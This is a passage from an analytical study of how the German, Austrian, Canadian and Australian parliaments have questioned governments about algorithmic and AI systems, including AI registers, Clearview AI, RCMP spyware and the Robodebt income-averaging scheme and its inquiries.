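Some rows in the list are unreliable, particularly on human control. One column records whether a system makes decisions fully automatically. The anti-money-laundering unit entered "yes" there, although it described its model as purely an aid to analysts. Other agencies entered "yes" for software that makes explanatory videos and for a method of sorting soil samples. The agencies seem to have interpreted the column differently, and nobody corrected the entries.

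Repeating the questions improved the answers. In 2024 the Left complained that the government had not explained what problem each system was meant to solve, and asked again. The July list has a column for this, although the entries from the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) only refer the reader back to the system's purpose.

The Left had less success with its questions about risk assessment. In January 2022 the government said that agencies had not used a risk classification in the great majority of cases. It listed some exceptions, including one from the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency, which gave its risk classes as "freshly infected" and infected more than six months ago. Those are the results of a medical model, but The Left had asked whether anyone had assessed the risk of using the model. The party submitted a follow-up that year, and the government replied mainly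 about risk classification. In May 2023 the government reported that a test phase meant to produce suitable risk classes was continuing. By November 2025 it was relying on the classes in the AI Act, with each agency classifying its own systems.

The answers also record a lack of progress. The government had planned an office, known as ABOS, to assess the algorithms of police and other security agencies. In 2023 it said that the work was unfinished. In 2024 it said that it was pressing ahead with the project but had not yet completed it, and in 2025 it repeated that answer word for word. Three such answers in a row suggest that the project has stalled, which a single answer would not have suggested.

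### What police, intelligence and defence withheld

In January 2022 the government listed a number of the BKA's systems but withheld two others. In May 2023 it refused to answer any questions about the police or the intelligence services. It argued that even naming the suppliers could lead people under observation to change how they communicate. It also ruled out a classified answer, because it could not accept "under any circumstances" the risk of the information getting out. It said its refusal neither confirmed nor denied anything.

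Four months later the federal government published a list of 24 police systems on the Bundestag's website, 16 at the BKA and eight at the Federal Police, without giving a reason for the change. The list included facial recognition, fingerprint matching and software that sorts the pictures on seized phones into categories such as drugs and weapons. For two of the BKA's systems, which recognise weapons and fingerprint ridges, the government named the purpose but withheld the method, the data and the supplier, as it could have done in May.

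The published details show that the BKA had been using a video analysis platform from the company Digivod since 2018, at about €300,000 a year and without a tender. It had bought its facial recognition system and had no information on how the manufacturer had trained it, because that was a trade secret. Police had not classified the risk of 14 of the 24 systems. The BKA rated its facial recognition as low or minimal risk, but its research into the uses and abuses of Midjourney, an image generator, as high risk. It could not supply a risk class for a tool that reads identity documents, because of "staff absence".

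The 2024 list repeated the BKA's 16 systems and increased the Federal Police's entries to 13, including video analysis to spot danger at railway stations. The intelligence services continued to refuse to list theirs. In November 2025 the government extended the refusal to the defence ministry's whole area of responsibility. It argued that opponents could use a list of AI projects to judge the army's readiness and plan attacks.

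The government bases all these refusals on *Staatswohl*, the welfare of the state, which it treats as equal in constitutional rank to parliament's right to information. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a government with secrets to protect must look for another way to inform parliament, such as a classified answer. The government cited that ruling in its answers of May 2023, July 2024 and November 2025. It also cites a passage exempting information that obviously has to stay secret, and says that a classified answer would not protect the intelligence services or the armed forces well enough.

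Some of the government's reasons for withholding information are good. If a hostile service learned which commercial data an intelligence agency buys, it could tamper with the data before the sale or try to place its own people with the supplier. These are arguments for withholding data sources and suppliers, but not for withholding everything. The government concedes that purposes such as "image recognition" would surprise nobody. It worries about revealing the combination of purpose, method and data. A list of purposes alone would avoid that, and the police list of September 2023 shows that the government can produce one.

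Alternatively, committees that meet in secret can do the checking. In 2023 and 2024 the Left asked how often the government had briefed such committees on the security agencies' AI. Both times the government replied that it reported continually and as needed, but it gave no number. The Left did not ask again in 2025.

### The 2025 answer and the public register

The November 2025 answer has no list like those of 2022 to 2024. For each system's purpose, method, results and data, the government referred the Left to its "marketplace of AI possibilities" (MaKI), a public website where agencies enter their AI systems so that others can find and reuse them. MaKI also serves as an AI register. The government put suppliers, costs, staff training and the remaining details in annexes. The main text does not show which ministries answered in full, and its clearest statement about any single ministry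 is the refusal to answer for defence.

The register is an improvement for most purposes. Members of the public can consult it without waiting for an opposition party to ask, and it shows each system's risk class under the AI Act. In June 2024 the Left had asked whether the government planned a register like the Dutch one, and the government replied that it was taking the idea into account in its marketplace project. The Left's questions may have helped bring the register about, but the government attributes it to the need to avoid duplicate development and to demands from civil society.

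However, the register makes change over time harder to track, because agencies can edit or delete entries on a website, while a printed list fixes what the government said on a given date. The 2025 annexes preserve the suppliers and costs, but finding out in 2028 what those systems did in 2025 will require an archived copy of the site. The Left could restore the series by asking for the total and a full copy of the entries on a fixed date.

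It is also unclear how complete the register is. The Left called it voluntary and asked whether the government would make it compulsory for all levels of government, for federal bodies only, or not at all. The government chose none of these options and instead described rules for making entries, which the ministries had agreed among themselves and which allow exceptions for security and secrecy. State and local governments, which run most of Germany's police forces and schools, had barely begun to take part, though five of the 16 states and some municipalities had tested the site.

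The government avoided another question in the same way. The Left asked which systems agencies had stopped using because the AI Act now prohibits them. The government replied that it uses no prohibited systems, which leaves open whether it had used any before.

### Questions about newer systems

In June 2026 the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit* reported that at least one speech by Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, was entirely AI-generated, and that AI had probably written whole passages of others. His ministry had sent the November 2025 answer. Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026) took up the report in *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung*, a question printed on 17 July. The government's answer (Bundesregierung, 2026) appeared two weeks later.

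Journalists found this out first, and members could not have learned it from the earlier lists. The 2024 list included KIPITZ, a platform on which federal staff can have a language model draft, summarise or translate text, and noted that users must check the output. Members could learn from this that ministries could generate text, but not who was doing so or for what. A list of systems works well for a tool with one purpose, such as the fingerprint matcher, but for a general-purpose model it is more useful to ask what officials have done with it.

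Questions about AI have also come from outside the Left. In August 2026 the government answered one from the far-right AfD about the limits on AI in administrative decisions (Bundesregierung, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes*, 2026). The paper's heading carries the number 20/7753, which belongs to the previous parliament and is apparently a misprint. In November 2025 the government also said it was examining the potential of AI agents for federal, state and local administration.

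The Left has used its record to argue for a change of policy. Its motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, which calls on the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI seriously, cites seven papers from the series as proof that federal use is growing. The party could collect that evidence without anyone's consent, but a motion needs a majority to pass, and the Left has about a tenth of the seats.

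### Austria: one questionnaire, many letters

On 10 July 2025 Norbert Nemeth and other members of Austria's opposition Freedom Party sent ministers near-identical questions about AI in their departments. They first asked whether the ministry was using anything that fell under the term "artificial intelligence", and if so, where and for what purposes. Each minister replied separately. Babler (2025), the vice-chancellor, answered on 5 September. Stocker (2025), the chancellor, and Plakolm (2025), the minister for Europe, integration and family, answered on 10 September, the last day of the two months Austrian ministers have to reply.

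Stocker's letter runs to six pages and Plakolm's to two, although both came from the Chancellery. Plakolm answered questions one to nine together. Separate letters make each minister personally responsible for an answer, but they do not provide a single list of systems. Anyone who wanted a total would have to read them all and decide what counts as one system. Each ministry also had to judge what falls under "artificial intelligence". The Left's wording, which includes pattern recognition and partly automated processes, leaves less room to omit a simple scoring tool.

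Austria has no series comparable to Germany's because its questioners changed the question. In July 2023 Petra Oberrauner and other Social Democrats asked ministers about AI in public administration, starting with whether their departments had an AI strategy. The reply from the Bundesministerium für Kunst, Kultur, öffentlichen Dienst und Sport (2023), then responsible for the civil service, cited the government's national strategy, AIM AT 2030. A question about strategy tends to get that kind of answer, which provides no baseline for the question Nemeth asked two years later. By then the Social Democrats were in government, and their leader, Babler, was among the ministers who had to reply.

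## Canada: orders for returns and police technology

Canadian MPs can put one question to every department, as Austria's Freedom Party did, but the replies reach the House of Commons as one set of documents. Two police cases show what MPs can learn this way and where they have needed outside help.

### Returns and orders

The Canadian House of Commons' *Questions*, a chapter of the House's procedural manual, sets out the rules for written questions. After 48 hours' notice, a question goes on the Order Paper, the list of business before the House, and the MP may ask for a reply within 45 days. If the government misses that deadline, the matter goes automatically to a committee the MP has chosen, and its chair must call a meeting within five sitting days. The committee can ask officials to explain the delay, but neither it nor the Speaker can make the government answer.

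When a reply is too long to print in the record of debates, the government asks the House to make it an Order for Return. The House usually agrees, and the government tables the documents. The government has already decided to answer by that stage, although the name suggests compulsion. A return need not cover every part of the question, and the Speaker does not judge its quality.

The House can also order papers that the government has not offered. According to *Private Members' Business*, another chapter of the House of Commons manual, an MP may propose an order for papers that concern federal departments. To get letters between the government and a company, the House has to send an Address to the Governor General, the monarch's representative. On Wednesdays, the House either deals with these motions at once without debate or puts them off for a debate, which has rarely taken place since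 1986. An opposition party is better off proposing an order on a day when it chooses the subject of debate.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from websites and sells access to them. When a police officer uploads a picture, the software maps the face mathematically and returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. At the time, the database held more than three billion images.

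In late January 2020 the MP Charlie Angus asked the privacy commissioner, who reports to Parliament, to find out whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, was using Clearview. He worried that police could use it to identify people at Indigenous-led protests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) describes what followed. On 29 January the office asked the RCMP, which replied that it had not used Clearview. In February the press reported that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP. The RCMP then admitted, publicly and to the commissioner, that it had been using the tool. It had bought two licences in October 2019, and its officers had opened 17 free trial accounts.

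The RCMP's next answer was also unreliable. In May 2020 it told the commissioner that it had used Clearview 78 times: 19 to identify victims, 14 to look for suspects and 45 to test the tool. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP explained that some "uses" involved several searches for the same person, but the commissioner concluded that about 85% of the searches remained unexplained. The force had said it used Clearview mainly to rescue sexually abused children, yet only about 6% of the searches came from the accounts of its victim identification unit.

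The first denial may have been an honest mistake, since the RCMP had no system for tracking new tools that collect personal information. But if a minister had answered a written question in May 2020, they would probably have passed on the figure of 78, and nobody in Parliament could have checked it.

In June 2021 the commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because Clearview had collected the pictures unlawfully and a federal body may not collect personal information from such a source. The RCMP argued that the act did not require it to check whether a supplier was acting legally, but it agreed to adopt his recommendations. By then it could no longer use the tool, because Clearview had withdrawn from Canada in July 2020 during the commissioner's investigation of the company.

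The House's ethics committee (the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics) also studied facial recognition. At one hearing, according to the record on openparliament.ca, an MP surprised by a witness's answer read out the commissioner's finding about the two licences and asked whether he or the RCMP was in error. In October 2022 the committee recommended a moratorium on federal police use of facial recognition unless the privacy commissioner had been consulted or a judge had authorised it. The study put MPs' questions to the police on the record, but it relied on facts that the theft and the commissioner had already revealed.

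### The phone software

The second police case, which began with a question in Parliament, concerns surveillance software rather than AI. With a judge's approval, the police secretly install it on a suspect's phone or computer. They can then read encrypted messages, listen to calls and switch on the camera or microphone.

On 6 May 2022 the Conservative MP Tako Van Popta submitted question Q-566, about any government program that used phones and similar devices to watch Canadians or collect data from them. For each program since January 2020 he asked for eleven details, including its name, what data it collected and how, how many Canadians it had tracked, and whether the department had consulted the privacy commissioner beforehand. The government tabled its answer on 22 June. In it the RCMP disclosed that it used "on-device investigative tools" and named the two teams responsible, according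 to *Device Investigative Tools Used by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police* (2022), a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics.

Van Popta's wording was good because it described what the police might be doing without specifying a technology. The RCMP has never used Pegasus, the best-known spyware, so it could truthfully have answered "no" to a question about that product. The part about the privacy commissioner was just as useful because it concerned a fact. The RCMP replied that it had begun drafting a privacy assessment of the tools in 2021. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had not seen it, and told the committee that his office had learned about the tools from the media.

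In July the ethics committee voted to hold hearings and asked for the names of the software, the terms of its use and a list of warrants. RCMP Commissioner Brenda Lucki replied on 4 August (RCMP, 2022). She wrote that the force had used the tools in 32 investigations since 2017 and targeted 49 devices, although the judges' authorisations listed 144. She enclosed a sample warrant, a technical description and a table of the types of investigation, but withheld the warrant list, saying its release could affect current operations. She also refused to name the software because criminals might learn to defeat it and foreign partners' investigations might suffer. When asked about any wiretapping of MPs or their staff, she answered only that the information would not be provided.

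Some MPs wanted to push for more information. According to IT Business' *RCMP*, a news report on the first hearing, the committee's chair called the letter "disappointing", and the Conservative MP James Bezan proposed that the House's law clerk vet further documents for members to read in private. That was a sensible compromise for material that really could help criminals. The committee's November report still did not name any tool that the RCMP used.

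The hearings added context to the written answer. The committee heard 12 witnesses in four public meetings and one private one. Daniel Therrien, privacy commissioner until that June, said he was surprised by how intrusive the tool was and how long the police had used it. The committee recommended that the law require federal bodies to assess the privacy risks of high-risk tools before using them and to send the assessments to the commissioner.

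The RCMP already had a process meant to do much of this, the National Technology Onboarding Program, which screens new tools. Sergeant Dave Cobey told the committee that the program grew out of the Clearview finding. Yet a year after that finding, the privacy commissioner again learned about a police tool from the news.

### Questions about AI, and the register

MPs have asked about AI directly since at least 2023. Some questions were very broad, such as one in January 2023 about which bodies used AI, for what and at what cost. A question printed by openparliament.ca in November 2023 was better designed. It asked each department whether anyone had broken the federal rules on automated decision systems, and for the date and result of every algorithmic impact assessment, the questionnaire those rules require. A department that had automated decisions without an assessment would have had to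 admit it or give an incomplete answer.

CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that researchers outside government had also compiled a database of federal AI uses. It listed hundreds, when the government's public collection of impact assessments had 18 entries. In one of these uses, a trial that ended in March 2021, the defence department tested software that shortlisted job candidates and assessed their personalities.

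In September 2025 the Conservative MP Michael Kram asked whether the immigration department used AI in its assessments, which programs it used, since when, how many jobs they had replaced and what protected applicants from mistaken refusals (House of Commons, *Q-336*, 2025). The answer took 47 days, as the RCMP's had in 2022. That is the 48 hours' notice plus the full 45 days allowed, so departments seem to use all the time they have.

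The largest recent return came from a question by another Conservative, Jagsharan Singh Mahal. He asked departments, agencies and state-owned corporations for their AI contracts, subscriptions, pilot projects and other arrangements from January 2023 to 9 March 2026. *Federal government spent more than $800M on AI agreements over 3 years* (The Canadian Press, 2026) puts the total from the replies at about 831 million Canadian dollars. The AI minister's spokesperson objected that this was not a total for government purchases of AI tools. The objection is fair, because a $350 million payroll contract and a $240 million investment in the AI company Cohere make up about 70% of the total.

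The individual entries are more useful than the total. Veterans Affairs had spent nearly all of its $25.1 million on a tool that summarises veterans' medical records for the officials who decide disability claims. The tax agency had a $17.5 million contract for software that can flag "high-risk users". These are more likely to be people with accounts on the agency's network than taxpayers, because the supplier, SailPoint, sells software for controlling access to computer systems, but an MP would need to ask a follow-up question to be sure.

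The two main intelligence agencies refused to disclose more than they had already published. The public broadcaster withheld the value of contracts it had not put out to tender. Several bodies, including the RCMP, could not answer because they did not keep the information in a central database. Five years earlier, the commissioner had told the RCMP to start tracking new ways of collecting personal information. A force that cannot list its AI contracts may also struggle to identify which of its AI tools collect such information, though the two records are different.

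Canada already had a federal AI register when Mahal asked. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced it on 28 November 2025, with over 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register covers systems at every stage from early research to full use, but leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Its total has the same weakness as the German counts, because it combines experiments and working systems, but the register does give each system's status.

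In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Scassa counted 409 entries in the register's first version. Each entry lists a system's purpose, developer, data sources and expected results, and whether it uses personal data. The fields she lists do not include cost, which Mahal's return provides. Scassa also wanted the register to cover human oversight and to link to impact assessments. The government had promised something closer to this in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, which describes a register that would cover how each model was trained and what the department had done to find and reduce bias. But the plan's measure of success was only an early version built from existing data, and the secretariat had marked the commitment complete by December 2025.

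Some of that existing data came from answers to parliamentary questions, which the Government of Canada's description of the register lists among its sources, along with impact assessments and freedom-of-information requests. Ministers now use the register to answer questions. A Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat *Question Period Note* (2026), which suggests replies for the minister, mentions it, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, cited it when a committee asked him about federal AI. An MP who accepts that answer may be getting information that other MPs had already obtained. Questions about costs, error rates and abandoned systems are more likely to produce new information.

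MPs may soon have a permanent committee on AI to pursue such answers. In *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, Legree (2026) reported on 1 December that a proposal to create one was attracting interest from several parties.

### When the government did not obey an order

The House's strongest recent attempt to force the government to hand over documents concerned Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a publicly funded body that gave grants to green technology companies, and was unrelated to AI. In June 2024 the auditor general found that the body had funded ineligible projects and mishandled conflicts of interest. On 10 June the House, in which the governing Liberals had no majority, ordered the government to give the body's documents to the law clerk, who was to pass them to the RCMP.

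Departments held back some documents and blacked out parts of others. The government argued that using the House's power to gather material for the police threatened police independence and people's rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The police commissioner had also warned that the order could look like a way around normal investigative safeguards. On 26 September the Speaker, Greg Fergus, ruled that the House had an undoubted right to order any documents it considered necessary and that the government had not fully complied.

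His ruling allowed the Conservatives to move that a committee examine the matter, but it did not produce the documents. Debate on the motion took priority over nearly all other business until the winter break. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and the debate before MPs had voted on the motion. Prorogation also cancels unanswered written questions. An order for papers survives prorogation but lapses when Parliament is dissolved for an election, as happened that March. Australian governments have also outlasted Senate orders, but the Canadian House lost more in its attempt because the debate displaced an autumn of ordinary business.

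An order for an AI contract would be easier to obey, since it could name a single agreement and its test results. It would not need to involve the police, so the government would lose its best argument from 2024. Departments would probably still black out prices and technical details as commercial secrets. The public broadcaster cited the Access to Information Act when it withheld contract values from Mahal, but under Fergus's ruling an exemption in that act should not override an order of the House. MPs could ask the law clerk to vet the papers, as Bezan proposed for the spyware documents. They would need a separate Address to get the government's letters to the supplier.

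Enforcement is the harder problem. In 2024 the opposition parties were willing to stop the House's work for months because they held a majority and an auditor had found misspent money. They are unlikely to do that over a software contract unless someone has already shown that the software caused harm, and showing that may require the contract.

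## Australia: Robodebt and the legal advice the Senate could not obtain

The Australian Senate also fought a government for documents. The dispute lasted more than two years and concerned a single automated scheme, Robodebt, which raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. Senators wanted the legal advice behind the scheme. Ministers refused on grounds of public interest immunity and were still withholding the advice when the Senate's inquiry ended in May 2022. Fourteen months later, a government-appointed royal commission published what the lawyers had said.

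### How income averaging worked

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, designed and operated the scheme, while the Department of Social Services looked after welfare policy and law. Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, because the aim is to support people when they have little or no income. The tax office's records are less detailed. They show what an employer paid someone over a period, which the employer could report as the whole financial year.

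*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation report, describes how Robodebt's software divided a person's yearly income by the 26 fortnights in the year and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as income the person had failed to declare. The department then invited the person to disprove this, and if they did not, it demanded repayment of part of the benefit.

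A simplified example shows the error. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, which they report correctly. Their income for the year is A$26,000. Dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. For every fortnight on benefit, the system compares A$1,000 with the reported zero and infers A$1,000 of undeclared income, or A$13,000 in all. It then raises a debt for the benefit that the person would have lost at that income, although the person owes nothing. (The real system had extra rules for some circumstances, and a small income did not reduce a benefit.)

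Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in the example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the A$26,000 would have been spread over only the first 13 fortnights. But many people on benefits have neither steady pay nor exact dates in their tax records. In an article for Austaxpolicy, a researcher who had written an expert report for the royal commission noted that students were especially exposed to errors, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

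Human Services had compared tax and welfare records for years, but its staff used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with as little staff time as possible. These figures come from the royal commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients now had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to recipients so that they would respond online.

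The department defended averaging as a last resort for people who did not reply. But only about 40% of people had made contact in its own 2015 pilots, so it had reason to expect that averaging would be the usual method. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. A 2014 test should also have worried the department, because just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not show how large the differences were or how many of the averaged debts were too high.

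In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging produced wrong debts. But outsiders could not see that Social Services' own lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. Of the five questions in this comparison, Australians could answer how the system worked within months of its full launch, but it took more than six years to answer who approved it and on what advice.

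### The 2017 inquiry

The Senate's first inquiry began within months of Robodebt's full launch in September 2016. In *Design, scope, cost-benefit analysis, contracts awarded and implementation*, published on 21 June 2017, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee found that the scheme had affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017, when the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

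The committee had more trouble finding out how often the letters were wrong. The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017) reported that the committee could not get a good estimate because Human Services denied that there were any errors. The department regarded a letter as a request for information, and a wrong debt as the result of a recipient's failure to supply it. Senators would have done better to ask how many averaged debts the department had later reduced or cancelled, since that question doesn't depend on how an error is defined. The committee did learn that the scheme had recovered A$24 million in its first six months, against a target of A$300 million for the year.

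The committee recommended suspending the scheme until the department had fixed its unfairness. It also wanted specialist staff to "immediately" reassess every debt calculated by averaging, using income data from employers (HuffPost), which would have meant abandoning averaging. The government presented its response on 28 September 2017 (Services Australia, *Government response to the Community Affairs References Committee Report*) and refused to suspend the scheme (Computerworld, *Government rejects call to suspend Centrelink 'robo-debt' system*).

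In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had already criticised many features of the system but concluded that its rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The government cited his report against journalists, academics, welfare groups and the Senate committee. The committee was at a disadvantage because its members were politicians, and those from the government could disown its report, while the Ombudsman was a neutral official who appeared to have checked the law. It later emerged that officials had misled him.

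### The court cases

Some recipients had won their cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual debts. Several of its members held that an average, by itself, could not prove a debt. Human Services applied each ruling only to the person concerned and kept averaging for everyone else. It should have referred the rulings to Social Services for a possible appeal, but did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so senators could not look them up.

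The government found the Federal Court harder to avoid than the Senate. In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, asked the court to review their debts. In March government lawyers advised Human Services that it had no legal basis for Masterton's debt. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging, and asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. In September he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. The government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged tax data alone.

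Recipients began a class action that same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim, and the government announced that it would refund the money. It eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Bouwmeester's figure of about 470,000 people who received wrongful demands is higher, perhaps because it includes people who never paid anything. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Mandarin's *Bases loaded as robodebt royal commission gets underway* describes a settlement of A$1.8 billion. That figure is very close to the value of the debts written off, so it probably consists mostly of debt relief and should not be added to the other figures.

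The scheme therefore ended because two people sued and the government's lawyers would not promise that the government could win. The first Senate inquiry had recommended much the same result two years earlier. Senators still did not know what ministers and officials had known when they approved the scheme, and the settlements had prevented the trials that might have revealed it.

### The order for legal advice

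The Senate had started a second inquiry, *Centrelink's compliance program*, on 31 July 2019, before the government gave up averaging. The Community Affairs References Committee was due to report that December, but the Senate extended the deadline six times, finally to May 2022. Most of the delay came from the dispute over documents.

In February 2020 the committee, led by Labor and the Greens, reported that the minister for government services, Stuart Robert, had claimed immunity over the legal advice. The Senate then ordered the government to release it, according to Sadler's *Senate orders release of robodebt advice*. The minister argued that disclosure could prejudice the Commonwealth's position in legal proceedings, according to a Senate Community Affairs committee report on the 2019–20 estimates.

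The argument had some merit in early 2020. The government was defending a class action, and a defendant does not normally have to give the other side its lawyers' opinions. But the Senate committee could have read the advice in private, an option discussed by the government senators who dissented from its September 2020 report. The argument also depended on litigation being under way, and the main case ended in November 2020.

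That September report, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Centrelink's compliance program* (2020), covered three claims of immunity. Two concerned the legal advice, and the third concerned an Executive Minute of 12 February 2015, the brief in which Human Services had first put the scheme to ministers. Senators and campaigners knew the minute existed because the Ombudsman had cited it in a footnote to his April 2017 report. Warren had requested it under freedom-of-information law in *Copy of Executive Minute to the Minister for Social Services re*, quoting the page and footnote number, but Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, refused. Here citizens did no better than senators, whereas British requesters got documents about the Universal Credit model that MPs had not obtained.

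InDaily's *Senate call for independent review into Centrelink robo-debt* (2020) reported that the Senate voted on 2 September 2020 to require an explanation of the claims. Robert sat in the House of Representatives, so the task fell to Anne Ruston, the social services minister and a senator. The Canberra Times reported that she had until 6 October, budget day. A week after the deadline, Rachel Siewert, the Greens senator who chaired the committee, complained that the government had not provided the information (The Greens, *Government defies Senate and fails to provide information on legal advice*).

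The committee could still question officials. The Mandarin reported that on 31 July 2020 Kathryn Campbell, then the head of Social Services and previously of Human Services, told the committee that the department's way of working out income had been legally insufficient. The government had already conceded this in court. Oral evidence gave the committee the lawyers' conclusion only after it was public, and did not show when they had first reached it.

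In 2021 Linda Reynolds became minister for government services and continued the refusal. Services Australia now argued that the Commonwealth might still face legal action despite settling the class action, according to Government News. That argument could justify refusal indefinitely, since someone can always sue. The committee rejected it and asked for the documents by 24 August. Siewert told the Senate that it had never accepted legal professional privilege, the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice to a client, as a reason to refuse information to parliament. A government could properly refuse only on the ground that disclosure would harm the public interest, and in her view this government had not shown such harm (InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret*).

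The committee had little to threaten the minister with, as its next proposal shows. In November 2021 it asked the Senate to set a new deadline of 1 pm on the 24th for revised answers and the Executive Minute. The minister could meet it by promising to hand the material over in private an hour later. If she did neither, she would have to explain herself after question time, and senators could debate the matter for up to 60 minutes. That gave her little reason to release papers that could bring months of criticism. The Australian Government (2022) reprinted the proposal in its formal reply almost a year later and "noted" it as a matter for the Senate.

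In May 2022 the Senate Community Affairs References Committee gave up on getting the papers itself and called its last report *Accountability and justice: Why we need a Royal Commission into Robodebt* (2022). ZDNet quoted the committee's complaint of "entrenched resistance and opacity" from ministers and departments. The committee had also described how the scheme affected people. A passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) includes testimony from a recipient whom officials had wrongly told that their circumstances had changed.

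### What the Royal Commission obtained

Labor won the election that month and in August set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes with a budget of A$30 million. The commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 notices to give information. The Commonwealth supplied over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence in 303 hours of hearings. Holmes reported on 7 July 2023.

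Commissioner Holmes succeeded where the Senate failed partly because of her legal powers, but O'Donovan (2023), in *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution?*, points out that her work also depended on the government selectively waiving legal privilege. The ministers who waived it belonged to a different party from those who had run the scheme, so the advice embarrassed their opponents. A royal commission would find it harder to obtain such advice about a sitting government's own program, and the government decides whether to hold one. In the Netherlands, by contrast, parliament itself set up the sworn inquiry into childcare benefits.

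The table lists the main warnings in the record that Holmes published. All the warnings predate the Senate's order of February 2020.

| Date | Warning | What officials or ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services doubted that averaged debts complied with the legislation | Human Services went on developing the scheme |
| January 2015 | A Social Services official strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against it | She told him she would raise it with Human Services and her own secretary |
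| February 2015 | The Executive Minute told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law | Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work; the later cabinet proposal denied the need |
| August 2018 | A draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz found averaging impermissible | Social Services never had it finalised and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for Masterton's debt | Human Services cut the debt to zero and sought another opinion |
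| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government settled Amato's case and stopped relying on averages alone |

The 2018 draft is the most damaging, because officials had asked outside lawyers the right question and received a clear answer, but the scheme ran for another 15 months. Leaving an opinion in draft also makes it easier to overlook, and Holmes recommended that departments, within three months, either finalise such advice or record why they had not.

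The early advice was more cautious, with the lawyers writing in 2014 that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". An official could read that as a warning of risk rather than a prohibition. Not everyone who worked on the scheme saw the advice. LSJ reports that Holmes found no evidence that Social Services had passed it to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services sent Human Services a summary of its objections, and Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief.

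### Who misled whom

On 25 March 2015 a committee of cabinet approved the scheme. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Holmes concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead cabinet, but she could not conclude that two of his subordinates had meant to. Her overview gives a plausible reason for leaving out the legal problem. Averaging would have needed a retrospective change to the rules under which people had already received benefits, and a bill to make that change would have met opposition in parliament. The Senate would also have learned about averaging from the bill before the first letter went out.

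Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The chapter stayed sealed for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily. In it, she found that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee. She also found that Morrison, who had since served as prime minister, took no step to ensure that the departments prepared the changes to the law he had agreed to.

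The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation. The commission heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days in 2025. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the cabinet submission, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

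Morrison (2026) welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, arguing that it cleared him of misleading cabinet and showed that his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging had not been untrue. The later investigation's conclusions about individuals deserve more weight than the sealed chapter's because it had more documents and could question the same witnesses again. Those conclusions do not affect the findings about what the advice contained or when it arrived.

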